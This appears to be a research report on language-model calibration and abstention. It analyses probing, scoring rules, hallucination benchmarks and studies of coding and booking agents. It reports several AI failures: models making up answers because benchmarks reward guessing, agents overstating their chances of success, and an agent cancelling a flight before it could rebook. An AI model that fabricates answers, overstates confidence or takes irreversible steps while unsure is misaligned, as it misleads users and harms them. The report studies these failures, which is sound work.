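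Kumaran's finding could also come from a poor estimate that the model really uses. Suppose token probability gives two answers the same 60% chance of being correct, but the model, for reasons unrelated to the truth, comes to believe that one has an 80% chance and the other 40%. It reports both figures honestly and commits only to the answer it rates at 80%. After subtracting the shared 60%, the remainders of +20 and −20 points predict the decision but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. Kumaran's test assumes that errors in stated confidence don't affect the decision unless they belong to a separate decision component.

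Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. A probe for whether the model would later abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the probes reached 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appears after the question.

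The answers form two clusters along the decision probe's direction. The smaller cluster holds 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. This looks more like a decision already made than a graded estimate. But the clusters may be less distinct than they appear, because their reported separation would imply an AUROC of about 0.98, and the probe achieved only 0.94 on questions outside its training data.

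Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 using directions from the first phase, which had no abstention option, and so avoided the main circularity in the earlier steering experiment. Steering towards low stated confidence increased abstention even after Kumaran removed the part of the direction that overlapped with token probability. Steering with the part of the token-probability direction that didn't overlap with stated confidence also changed abstention. Stated confidence and token probability therefore both seem to carry information that influences the decision to abstain.

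A model's readiness to answer can raise the confidence it reports, which can mislead a tester about why it is overconfident. Suppose the museum's assistant has evidence that makes a date 60% likely to be right. The penalty for an error is 3, so it should answer only above 75%, but it answers whenever the chance exceeds 50%. Because it is ready to give the date, it reports 85% confidence. A tester who takes 85% as its actual estimate will conclude that its belief is inflated and its threshold is sound, since 85% is above the proper threshold. The fault is actually in the threshold, and training the assistant to report 60% might change only the report.

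If the assistant really acts on a belief of 85%, the tester's diagnosis is correct. Telling the assistant that the probability is 60% would distinguish the two cases, as it did with Systems X and Y, if the assistant accepts that figure.

The same concern applies to RiskEval, in which Wang and colleagues found that models kept answering when their stated confidence was too low to justify risking the penalty. If readiness to answer had inflated that confidence, the models' real estimates would have been lower, and their answers even harder to justify. Stated confidence would then make the models' rule for deciding when to answer look less faulty than it was.

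### When a probe outperforms the model

A probe reads a model's activations instead of relying on its answers, but it may find information that the model doesn't use. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 patient messages and asked whether each contained a medical hazard. Physicians had judged 144 to be hazardous and 256 harmless. A probe trained on the model's activations separated the two groups with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model flagged only 45.1% of the hazards in its replies. Basu and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first and call the result a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

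That subtraction is invalid because the two percentages measure different things. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, but the detection rate does, and it can be anywhere from 0% to 100% however good the ranking is. A system that ranks cases perfectly but flags only the most obvious tenth of the hazards would have a gap of 90 points. A system that ranks cases at random but flags them all would have a gap of −50.

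A misplaced threshold alone could therefore produce both figures. Under the bell-curve model from signal detection theory, an AUROC of 98.2% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 3. A system with that sensitivity would detect 45% of hazards if its threshold were so high that it flagged only about one harmless message in 1,000. Its information would already be excellent, and it would need only a lower threshold.

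Qwen's replies also flagged 40 of the 256 harmless messages (15.6%), so their d′ was only about 0.9. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the probe was right on 96% of messages and the replies on 70%. The replies lost information that was available in the activations, and changing the threshold could not have recovered it.

Some of that loss comes from the scoring. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and often missed third-person advice, such as a recommendation to contact the patient's doctor. With a better program, the detection rate rose from 45.1% to 72.9%, so about half of the apparent misses were scoring errors.

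The probe's success may also overstate what the model knows. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A classifier that detected only whether a message was invented would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe also scored 96.4% at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing. It may have learned to detect either hazards or invented messages from the words preserved in the activations.

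Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by intervening in the models. They tested one method on Steerling-8B, which passes its computations through thousands of named medical concepts, and the others on Qwen.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
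| Fixing 20 hazard-related features at the level typical of detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching activations at one layer, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering towards the activations of detected hazards, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering in a random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Steering towards the activations of detected hazards, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

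The concept method worked best when it switched hazard concepts off, which should have made detection worse, and random concepts did about as well. Those corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. Strong steering gave the best result in Qwen but left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected.

Steering may have succeeded by helping the model use its information, or by lowering its threshold for flagging a message as hazardous. A lower threshold alone would correct misses and lose few correct detections, as strong steering did. The counts cover only hazardous messages, so they don't show whether false alarms also increased.

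### Is the information used?

The general objection to probes is that they can decode information the model doesn't use. A probe can combine activations in ways that no later layer does. If the model's decision doesn't depend on the decoded information, the probe's output isn't the model's estimate. The same objection applies to probes that detect the correct answer in a model while it agrees with a mistaken user.

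Kumaran and colleagues found that a probe of Gemma 3's activations just before it answered could predict whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.59. The part of the probe's output not already reflected in token probability or stated confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The activations may have held a little extra information about correctness, but there was no sign that the model used it when deciding whether to abstain.

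Causal tests can answer the objection. A researcher changes the activations along the probe's direction and checks whether the decision changes as predicted. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 passed this basic test in steering experiments, abstaining more when pushed towards low confidence. This is good reason to think that some confidence-related information drives abstention in these models.

A test must meet further conditions to show that the information works as an estimate. The direction should come from a setting without an abstention option, as in Kumaran's work on Gemma 4. It should also have more effect than a random direction of the same size, because Basu and colleagues found that random disturbances can also correct errors. Researchers should count both kinds of error, since changing the threshold reduces one kind but increases the other, while better use of information can reduce both.

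A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Fixing 20 hazard-related features in Qwen changed no decisions. The model might not use those features, or later layers might have compensated, as Basu and colleagues suggest. A transformer can carry the same information along several routes, so changing one route can have no effect even if the information matters.

### Why cutoffs work better than penalties

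Models in the Kumaran experiment abstained more when given a higher confidence cutoff, while those in RiskEval hardly reacted when the penalty for an error rose from 0.1 to 100. Yet a cutoff and a penalty can set the same threshold for answering. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) expresses a requested cutoff τ as a scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and abstaining earns nothing. With a cutoff of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Dividing both by 0.15 shows that this cutoff is equivalent to a penalty of 5.67 when a right answer earns 1.

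A model given a cutoff only has to compare its estimate with a number in the prompt, while a model given a penalty first has to work out the threshold, λ / (1 + λ). A model that skips this step would respond to cutoffs but ignore penalties, even if its estimate influences its decisions. Its fault would then be a misplaced threshold that doesn't change when the penalty does.

Earlier results fit this explanation. Models in RiskEval scored better on the hard questions when Wang and colleagues calculated the threshold and applied it for them. Telling the models to use their confidence changed almost nothing, but they still had to work out how much confidence the penalty required. Similarly, the cost statement that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave Qwen3.5-9B helped mainly when the model could reason first.

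Models more likely miss this step because they don't treat the penalty as a reason to calculate a threshold than because they lack the mathematical ability. The calculation is one division, and some models in RiskEval reason at length. Failing to connect the penalty to a threshold would also explain why, in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, models chose better when the prompt separated estimating confidence from weighing the payoffs.

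The evidence for this explanation is still indirect. The two experiments differed in their models, questions and prompt tone. RiskEval prompted models for their best answer, while the cutoff prompt presented abstaining as a chance to get expert advice. Moon's results complicate the explanation further. Small models often failed to follow explicit cutoffs, and two larger ones followed them much better when given probabilities than when using their own estimates, so a calculated threshold would not be enough for those models.

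A direct test would give one model the same questions under two prompts that differ only in how they state the rule. One would set a cutoff of 75% and the other a penalty of 3. If the model abstained properly with the cutoff but not with the penalty, the fault would lie in turning costs into a threshold. If it failed with both, the tester would have to check its estimate or whether it uses that estimate.

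## Why do models answer when they do not know?

Researchers have two main explanations for why a model makes up an answer instead of saying it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers judge models with tests that reward guessing, which would put the fault in the threshold. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found that a familiar name can switch off a model's tendency to decline, even when the model doesn't know the fact asked for, and that would be a fault in the belief. Both faults can occur in the same model, and ordinary hallucination scores don't separate them.

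### What pretraining makes unavoidable

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true. Their proof turns the model into a judge of statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. It then faces an equal mix of true statements and randomly chosen false ones. If |V| is the number of valid statements,

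error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often statements that the judge accepts appear in the model's output and in its training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ were large, the model could predict its training text better just by making all those statements more likely or less likely.

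A judge that knows nothing about a set of birthdays is wrong about half the time. The formula then implies that a model writing about those birthdays is wrong nearly every time.

For facts that follow no pattern, a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. That share estimates how often a new question will concern a fact the model has never seen, an idea from Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts corrections that, with 100 million training examples, lower the guaranteed rate to about 18%, minus a further term, δ.

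Rarity doesn't explain every error. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, yet models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would.

These results limit what a model can know, but they don't imply that it misjudges its chances of being right. If a model has never seen someone's birthday, the accurate estimate for any date is about 1 in 365, and a model with that estimate could decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions correctly and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates.

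They also write that a model which doesn't hallucinate must be poorly calibrated, but they define calibration differently from this report. Their measure, δ, compares how often the model and its training text produce certain statements. A model that declines every question about obscure birthdays does so far more often than its training text, so its δ can be large. Its estimates of how likely it is to be right can still match its results perfectly, which is what this report means by calibration.

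### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train the model further to be useful and truthful, then compare versions using benchmarks. Most of these are scored like the ordinary exam described earlier, with a penalty of 0 for a wrong answer, so a guess can only help the score.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing a factual error could score a 5 or 6.

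Ranking models by accuracy can favour the less careful one. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, because it declined to answer most questions. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The best threshold for a penalty of λ is λ/(1 + λ), which equals t for this penalty. A model that followed the instruction at every value of t would show what they call *behavioural calibration*. A tester can check for this using the model's right and wrong answers, without asking it to state a probability.

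They tested a version of this on four models in February 2026, using SimpleQA. In the table, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 0. The models received either no scoring rule or an equivalent one that gave half credit for declining. The last column adds a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges that the two answers disagree.

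| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule improved every score, which suggests that the models had some usable information about which answers were doubtful but didn't fully act on it until they were told the penalty for errors. The consistency check added a further gain by drawing on information that the models could produce but had not used well in their decisions.

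Without a stated rule, the same check lowered Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36%. It also cut wrong answers from about 47% to 15%, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

The experiment shows that ordinary grading discourages a useful fix, but not that such grading caused the models to hallucinate, since nobody trained matching models under different scoring rules. Stating the scoring rule also didn't eliminate the models' overconfidence. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

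### Damage to the estimates

The same training may also worsen the estimates. As evidence, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but afterwards they matched less well.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds a similar pattern in open-ended answers. It measures confidence by asking a question repeatedly and counting how often the answers have the same meaning. Nearly all the pretrained models tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Later training could break this calibration, and step-by-step reasoning could break it even in models that had only been pretrained.

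Models can also be underconfident. In mathematics, a model's most common answer can be right almost every time even though it appears in well under 100% of the samples. Confidence measured by how often the model gives that answer is then too low.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards is known to worsen calibration and increase hallucination. To see how this can happen, suppose a model gives one answer in 60% of samples and another in 40%, and each answer's chance of being right equals how often the model gives it. The model's average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always giving the first answer would earn 0.60, so training pushes the model to do that. A tester who measures confidence by repeated sampling will then find 100% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

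A zero penalty for wrong answers can therefore make a model guess too readily and also distort a common measurement of its estimate. The model's activations may still encode the 60% figure, but repeated sampling no longer reveals it.

### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

The rival explanation comes from research on models' activations. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features that each tend to respond to something recognisable. The researchers sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could correctly recall facts about them. Some features responded mainly to the known entities and others to the unknown ones.

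They then changed these features while the model ran. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat model refuse questions about things it knew, and strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about things it would otherwise have refused to discuss. The researchers had found the features in the pretrained model, so they concluded that chat training had reused an existing mechanism for recognising names.

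Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version. The researchers traced how features in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku strengthen or suppress one another. When the model acts as an assistant, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A question about Michael Jordan's sport activates features for known names and answers, which suppress the default, and the model answers "basketball". When the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the default features stay active and the model declines to answer.

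Artificially activating the "known answer" features made the model claim that Batkin plays chess. Suppressing the "can't answer" features also made it hallucinate.

This mechanism goes wrong when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The researchers attribute this to the model recognising Karpathy's name and suppressing its default, although it couldn't recall a specific paper.

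The model's estimate of whether it is right depends too much on the person and too little on the fact. Suppose the museum's assistant is right 95% of the time about when a famous painter was born and 20% of the time about when the painter finished a minor sketch. If familiarity with the painter leads it to estimate 80% for both, it has poor discrimination between facts about the same painter, even if it reliably tells famous painters from unknown ones.

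The interventions don't prove that the fault always lies in belief. Activating "known answer" features looks like raising the model's estimate that it knows the answer, while suppressing "can't answer" features looks more like lowering its threshold for answering. Both make the model answer, and researchers labeled the features by interpreting when they respond.

The two explanations differ on unfamiliar names. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, all three invented a meaning, and one suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". If familiarity alone caused hallucination, the models should have declined to answer about something so obscure. A habit of guessing explains their answers more easily, though parts of the abbreviation may have seemed familiar.

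A better test would compare questions about famous and obscure people that a model answers correctly equally often. If the model declined less often for famous people, familiarity would be affecting its decisions beyond its actual chance of being right. Kumaran and colleagues' study of GPT-4o weakly suggests that the effect is not large in that model, since confidence predicted abstention far better than how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. That measure is only a rough substitute for fame.

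### What a hallucination score shows

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions from several professional fields, with a penalty for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind it, reported at launch that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Scores have since risen a good deal, even though a new version in October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy.

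The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses three measures:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers as a share of all questions |
| Hallucination rate | wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
| Net score | right answers minus wrong answers, per 100 questions |

At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore gave 68 − 46 = 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and declined or only partly answered another 10. Its hallucination rate was about 69%, because it gave wrong answers to 22 of the 32 questions it didn't get right.

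Fable gave a full answer to roughly 90 questions and got 68 of them right, or 76%. The net score subtracts one point for each error, so the best threshold for answering is 50%. Fable's accuracy on these questions was well above that, so its answers were worth giving as a group.

A system can have a high hallucination rate without having made a bad decision. System A accurately estimated that each of its twenty answers had a 60% chance of being right, so it should answer every question when the penalty is 1. All eight of its failures are then wrong answers, which makes its hallucination rate 100%, but no other policy would earn it a higher expected score.

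We also cannot tell from these figures whether Fable overestimated its chances of being right on the 22 questions it got wrong, or thought its chances were low and answered anyway.

### Forcing an answer

A tester can learn more by rerunning the same questions and requiring an answer to each. For Fable, the 10 questions it didn't fully answer the first time would matter most. Suppose it declined all 10. If it gets only 1 right when forced to answer, it was good at choosing when to decline. If it gets 8 right, it is about as accurate on those questions as on the ones it first answered, so it was not declining the ones it was more likely to get wrong.

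Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA in both ways with GPT-5-mini:

| Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Telling GPT-5-mini to guess added answers to 61.7% of the questions but raised accuracy by only 5.8 points. If its original answers stayed equally accurate, about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the original ones. The model was therefore fairly good at recognising questions it would get wrong.

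We can use signal detection theory to estimate from these figures how well the model chose which questions to answer. A hit is answering a question the model would get right, and a false alarm is answering one it would get wrong. If we assume that the two runs would succeed on the same questions, the hit rate is 16.0/21.8, or 73%, and the false-alarm rate is 20.8/76.7, or 27%. This gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a criterion c of about 0.

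Because so many questions are beyond the model's knowledge, the best criterion at a penalty of 1 is about +1.0. A model with the same d′ and that criterion would give about 7 right and 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, for a score of about +4. GPT-5-mini's actual choices scored about −5. It answered too readily for that penalty, although it had received no scoring rule.

The tester should also record the model's confidence in every forced answer to tell a biased estimate from a misplaced threshold. Readiness to answer can inflate stated confidence, so it helps to compare stated confidence with another measure, such as agreement between repeated answers.

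### What restraint costs

Google's Gemini 4 models hallucinate much less often on AA-Omniscience. In Artificial Analysis' results, Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54. Together these imply an accuracy of about 59%. The next table shows how Fable 5.1 and Carbon would score at other penalties if they kept making the same choices.

| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
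|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partly answered | 10 | 37 |
| Score at a penalty of 0 | 68 | 59 |
| Score at a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score at a penalty of 3 | 2 | 45 |
| Score at a penalty of 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable does better when the penalty is below about 0.5, and Carbon does better above that. A user who can easily check the answers might reasonably prefer Fable, while someone who will act on them without checking should prefer Carbon.

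Fable may simply know more than Carbon, so the nine-point gap in accuracy doesn't necessarily show how much Carbon lost by holding back. Carbon lost only the right answers it would have given to the 37 questions it declined or partly answered. If it resembled GPT-5-mini and would have got about 9% of them right, it gave up only three or four right answers and avoided more than 30 wrong ones. If it would have got more than half of them right, its caution lowered its net score. The only way to find out is a run in which Carbon has to answer every question.

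Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model listed, at 4%. Since it wasn't among the top three on net score, its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. That is at least ten points below Carbon's, but again some of the difference may come from how much each model knows.

A model can hold back answers it is unsure of and still rank well when the leaderboard penalises errors. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon led the company's Intelligence Index in October 2026, and AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests in that index. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed Argon's gains on the index partly to less hallucination. These results fit the argument that scoring rules affect which models look best, though they don't show why Google's models became more cautious.

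### Reasoning and missing information

Training a model to reason at length can make it less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

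Later results show that this isn't inevitable. Both Gemini 4 models achieved their low hallucination rates with high reasoning settings. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions and o4-mini declined 2.6%, though both reason before answering.

A model might answer an impossible question because it misses the problem, or because it notices the problem and answers anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, tried to separate these cases. They used questions that lacked a necessary fact, such as one asking how long a journey takes without giving the distance. Another language model read each model's written reasoning and recorded whether the model being tested had noticed that the fact was missing. They checked this method against human judgements.

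Models that did well on solvable questions abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the incomplete ones. Training two open models on questions with missing facts, using ordinary reinforcement learning, raised abstention from 21.1% to 63.6% in a Qwen3 reasoning model and from 18.6% to 52.7% in a smaller DeepSeek model. The table shows what still went wrong after training.

| Share of incomplete questions | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
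|---|---|---|
| Noticed the missing information | 77.8% | 64.7% |
| Abstained | 63.6% | 52.7% |
| Noticed but answered anyway | at least 14.2% | at least 12.0% |
| Did not notice | 22.2% | 35.3% |

Gu and colleagues emphasise the cases in which a model noticed the problem but answered anyway. But assuming the models abstained only after noticing a problem, most of the remaining failures (about 61% for Qwen3 and 75% for DeepSeek) came from not noticing it. Those failures would still occur even if the models abstained every time they noticed a problem.

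When a model notices that information is missing and answers anyway, it may be ignoring a low estimate that its answer is right, or it may be acting on a high one. The estimate could be high, perhaps wrongly, if the model writes that a distance is missing, then assumes a typical value and judges that the user probably meant it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) labels a sentence as noting missing information even if the sentence goes on to propose an assumption, so the labels alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

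After the model notices the gap but before it answers, a tester could ask it how likely its assumption is to be right. If it gives a low figure and still answers without a warning, the decision rule is probably at fault, but if it gives a high figure for an assumption that nothing in the question supports, the problem is more likely its belief.

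## Why do agents act when they should stop or ask?

A user can check a doubtful answer from a chatbot before relying on it, but an agent may act before anyone can check. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some leading models cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and told the user the rebooking had failed.

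Errors also compound. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of getting ten steps right and a 36% chance of getting twenty right. An estimate that is high enough for one step may be too low for the whole task. The threshold should also be higher for steps that nobody can undo.

### Coding agents overestimate their chances

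Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well coding agents judge their chances of success. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. At several points, a second copy of each model estimated the attempt's chance of success. Before the attempt, it could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. During the attempt, it saw the work so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, either judging whether it was correct or searching for bugs first.

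| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | After an ordinary review | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate is too high, and estimates like these can make an agent act badly even if its threshold is right. With a penalty of 1 for failed work, an agent should hand in its work when its estimate is at least 50%. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate after an ordinary review was well above 50%, but if it handed in all its work, it would succeed on 35 of every 100 tasks and fail on 65, for a score of 35 − 65 = −30.

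The estimates were also poor at separating good work from bad. After an ordinary review, their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before the attempt did slightly better in all three models (0.53 to 0.64), although 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance. In one case, the first estimate was 45% because the model was unsure of the exact name of a browser setting it needed. The reviewer then saw a plausible-looking change and gave it 82%, but the change failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers who see finished work tend to judge how reasonable it looks instead of how hard the task was.

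Confidence usually fell during an attempt, but by similar amounts whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Between the last two points, the average must have matched the true success rate of 27%, yet Claude's AUROC at both points was only 0.52. An operator who stopped runs when Claude's confidence dropped would have stopped successful and failing runs at almost the same rate. Only Gemini's estimates became more informative during the attempt, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

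Searching for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates, but the models seem to have improved in different ways. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for changes that worked and 12 points for changes that failed, so they became less biased but no better at distinguishing the two. A simple statistical correction to GPT's ordinary estimates cut the expected calibration error to 1 point, compared with 30 after the search for bugs.

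Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working changes and 16 for failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. For these models, the search for bugs may have uncovered real problems, though the gap between working and failed changes isn't statistically significant for either model. In one example, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of working to a change that added a missing field to a list. The reviewer searching for bugs noticed that later code would still leave the field out and gave the change 25%, and it did fail.

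The second copy had its own instructions, so its estimates may differ from whatever estimate the first agent relied on when it wrote the code. The first agent also had no option to hand the task back. The study is therefore good evidence of faulty beliefs, but it can't show what the agents' thresholds are.

### Answering questions that nobody can answer

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) argues that an agent's decision rule can fail even when its stated beliefs barely change. Aggarwal, an independent researcher, asked 12 models whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days. Price direction over such a short period is close to a coin toss. Each model could give a probability, search the web for information available up to that day, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable.

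| What the model saw | Share of replies that gave an answer |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The question and two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The models' stated probabilities were on average 4.7 points away from 50% in the first condition and 7.7 points away with the full panel. Aggarwal concludes that the panel changed the models' willingness to act much more than their beliefs.

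But a small change in belief can cause a large change in behaviour if estimates are close to the threshold. Suppose a model answers whenever it estimates at least a 56% chance that its prediction is right. If its estimate rises from 54.7% to 57.7%, it switches from declining to answering. The prompt also required a probability only when a model answered, so the two averages cover different sets of replies.

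Most of the answers were also cautious. The 54.0% falls to 7.5% if we count only probabilities at least 15 points from 50%. A client who hears "about 55%" gets a weak forecast instead of a refusal, and the prompt gave no penalty that would make this a serious error.

In a separate run, Aggarwal tested whether the panel's effect depended on the information in it. Across 24 market situations, the 12 models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. They answered 38.3% of the time when the technical indicators came from a different date, and 36.8% when every number did.

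The invented panels worked about as well as the real ones, so useful market information can't explain the effect. But Aggarwal made the substitutions impossible to detect, so the models had the same reasons to trust both kinds of panel. The test therefore doesn't show whether a panel raised the models' estimates or lowered their thresholds.

The increase came mostly from three Claude models, which answered 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% of the time with the full panel, whether the full panel was real or entirely invented. Four other models never answered, although one of them mostly produced unreadable replies. Three more answered at least 88% of the time under every condition. Readiness to answer also varied between question sets, as it did between the benchmarks Dong and colleagues compared. In this run, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45.8% of the time with the full panel, but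 in another run it never answered the unpredictable questions at the highest level of evidence.

That other run covered cryptocurrency, sport and weather. It included questions that the models could answer from the panel, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The models answered 859 of these 864 questions and made one error, so they could read the panels. Two OpenAI models also answered every unpredictable question, but the rest answered some questions and declined others. Reading a number off a panel is much easier than recognising that a market is unpredictable, so these questions don't show that the models' estimates were sound.

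When Aggarwal told the models to judge, before acting, whether each market question was knowable, they said it was unknowable 90% of the time, even with the full panel. They answered fewer than 1% of the questions they had labelled unknowable. The overall answer rate fell from 54.0% to 10.2%, but an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%.

Aggarwal takes this as evidence that the models already had the right judgement but didn't use it. But the models may have formed that judgement only because they were prompted to, in which case the extra step would have improved their beliefs as well as their decisions.

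Tests of six open-weight models gave more direct evidence that models have information they don't use. The models estimated their predictive advantage on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Those estimates separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.887, and the best cutoff would have sorted 83.7% of the questions correctly. The models' own choices sorted only 67.9% correctly, or 73.9% if we leave out the cases in which they searched the web. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because Aggarwal used the right answers to choose the cutoff.

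The models' beliefs about the market were also faulty. Across 257 answers with the full panel, the stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.346 for predicting whether prices would rise, which is worse than guessing. When the models put the chance of a rise at 55% to 65%, prices rose only 35% of the time. The models tended to extend recent trends and agreed with one another 90% of the time, so a period of trend reversals could have made them all wrong at once. Even so, the probabilities gave no useful reason to answer, and the fact that they stayed near 50% doesn't show that the models' beliefs were sound.

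### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

Liu and colleagues built AgentAbstain to test whether agents can tell when to act and when to stop. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, including mailboxes and travel systems. One task in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other has a single change that gives the agent a reason to decline or ask.

In the first version of one task pair, the agent must save the ticket from an email about booking STN-48291. The second version omits the booking number, and the inbox contains several plausible emails. Other pairs involve contradictory instructions, a broken tool or information labelled confidential. An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the first version and declines or asks in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

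The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they should have declined or asked about.

Liu and colleagues also calculated d′ and c, but they treated abstention as the response, so a positive c means that a model is readier to act. The table reverses the sign of c to match FLIPACT, where a negative c means readier to act, and leaves sensitivity (d′) unchanged. The last two columns show the approximate rates these values imply.

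| Model | d′ | c, sign reversed | Goes ahead when it should | Goes ahead when it should stop or ask |
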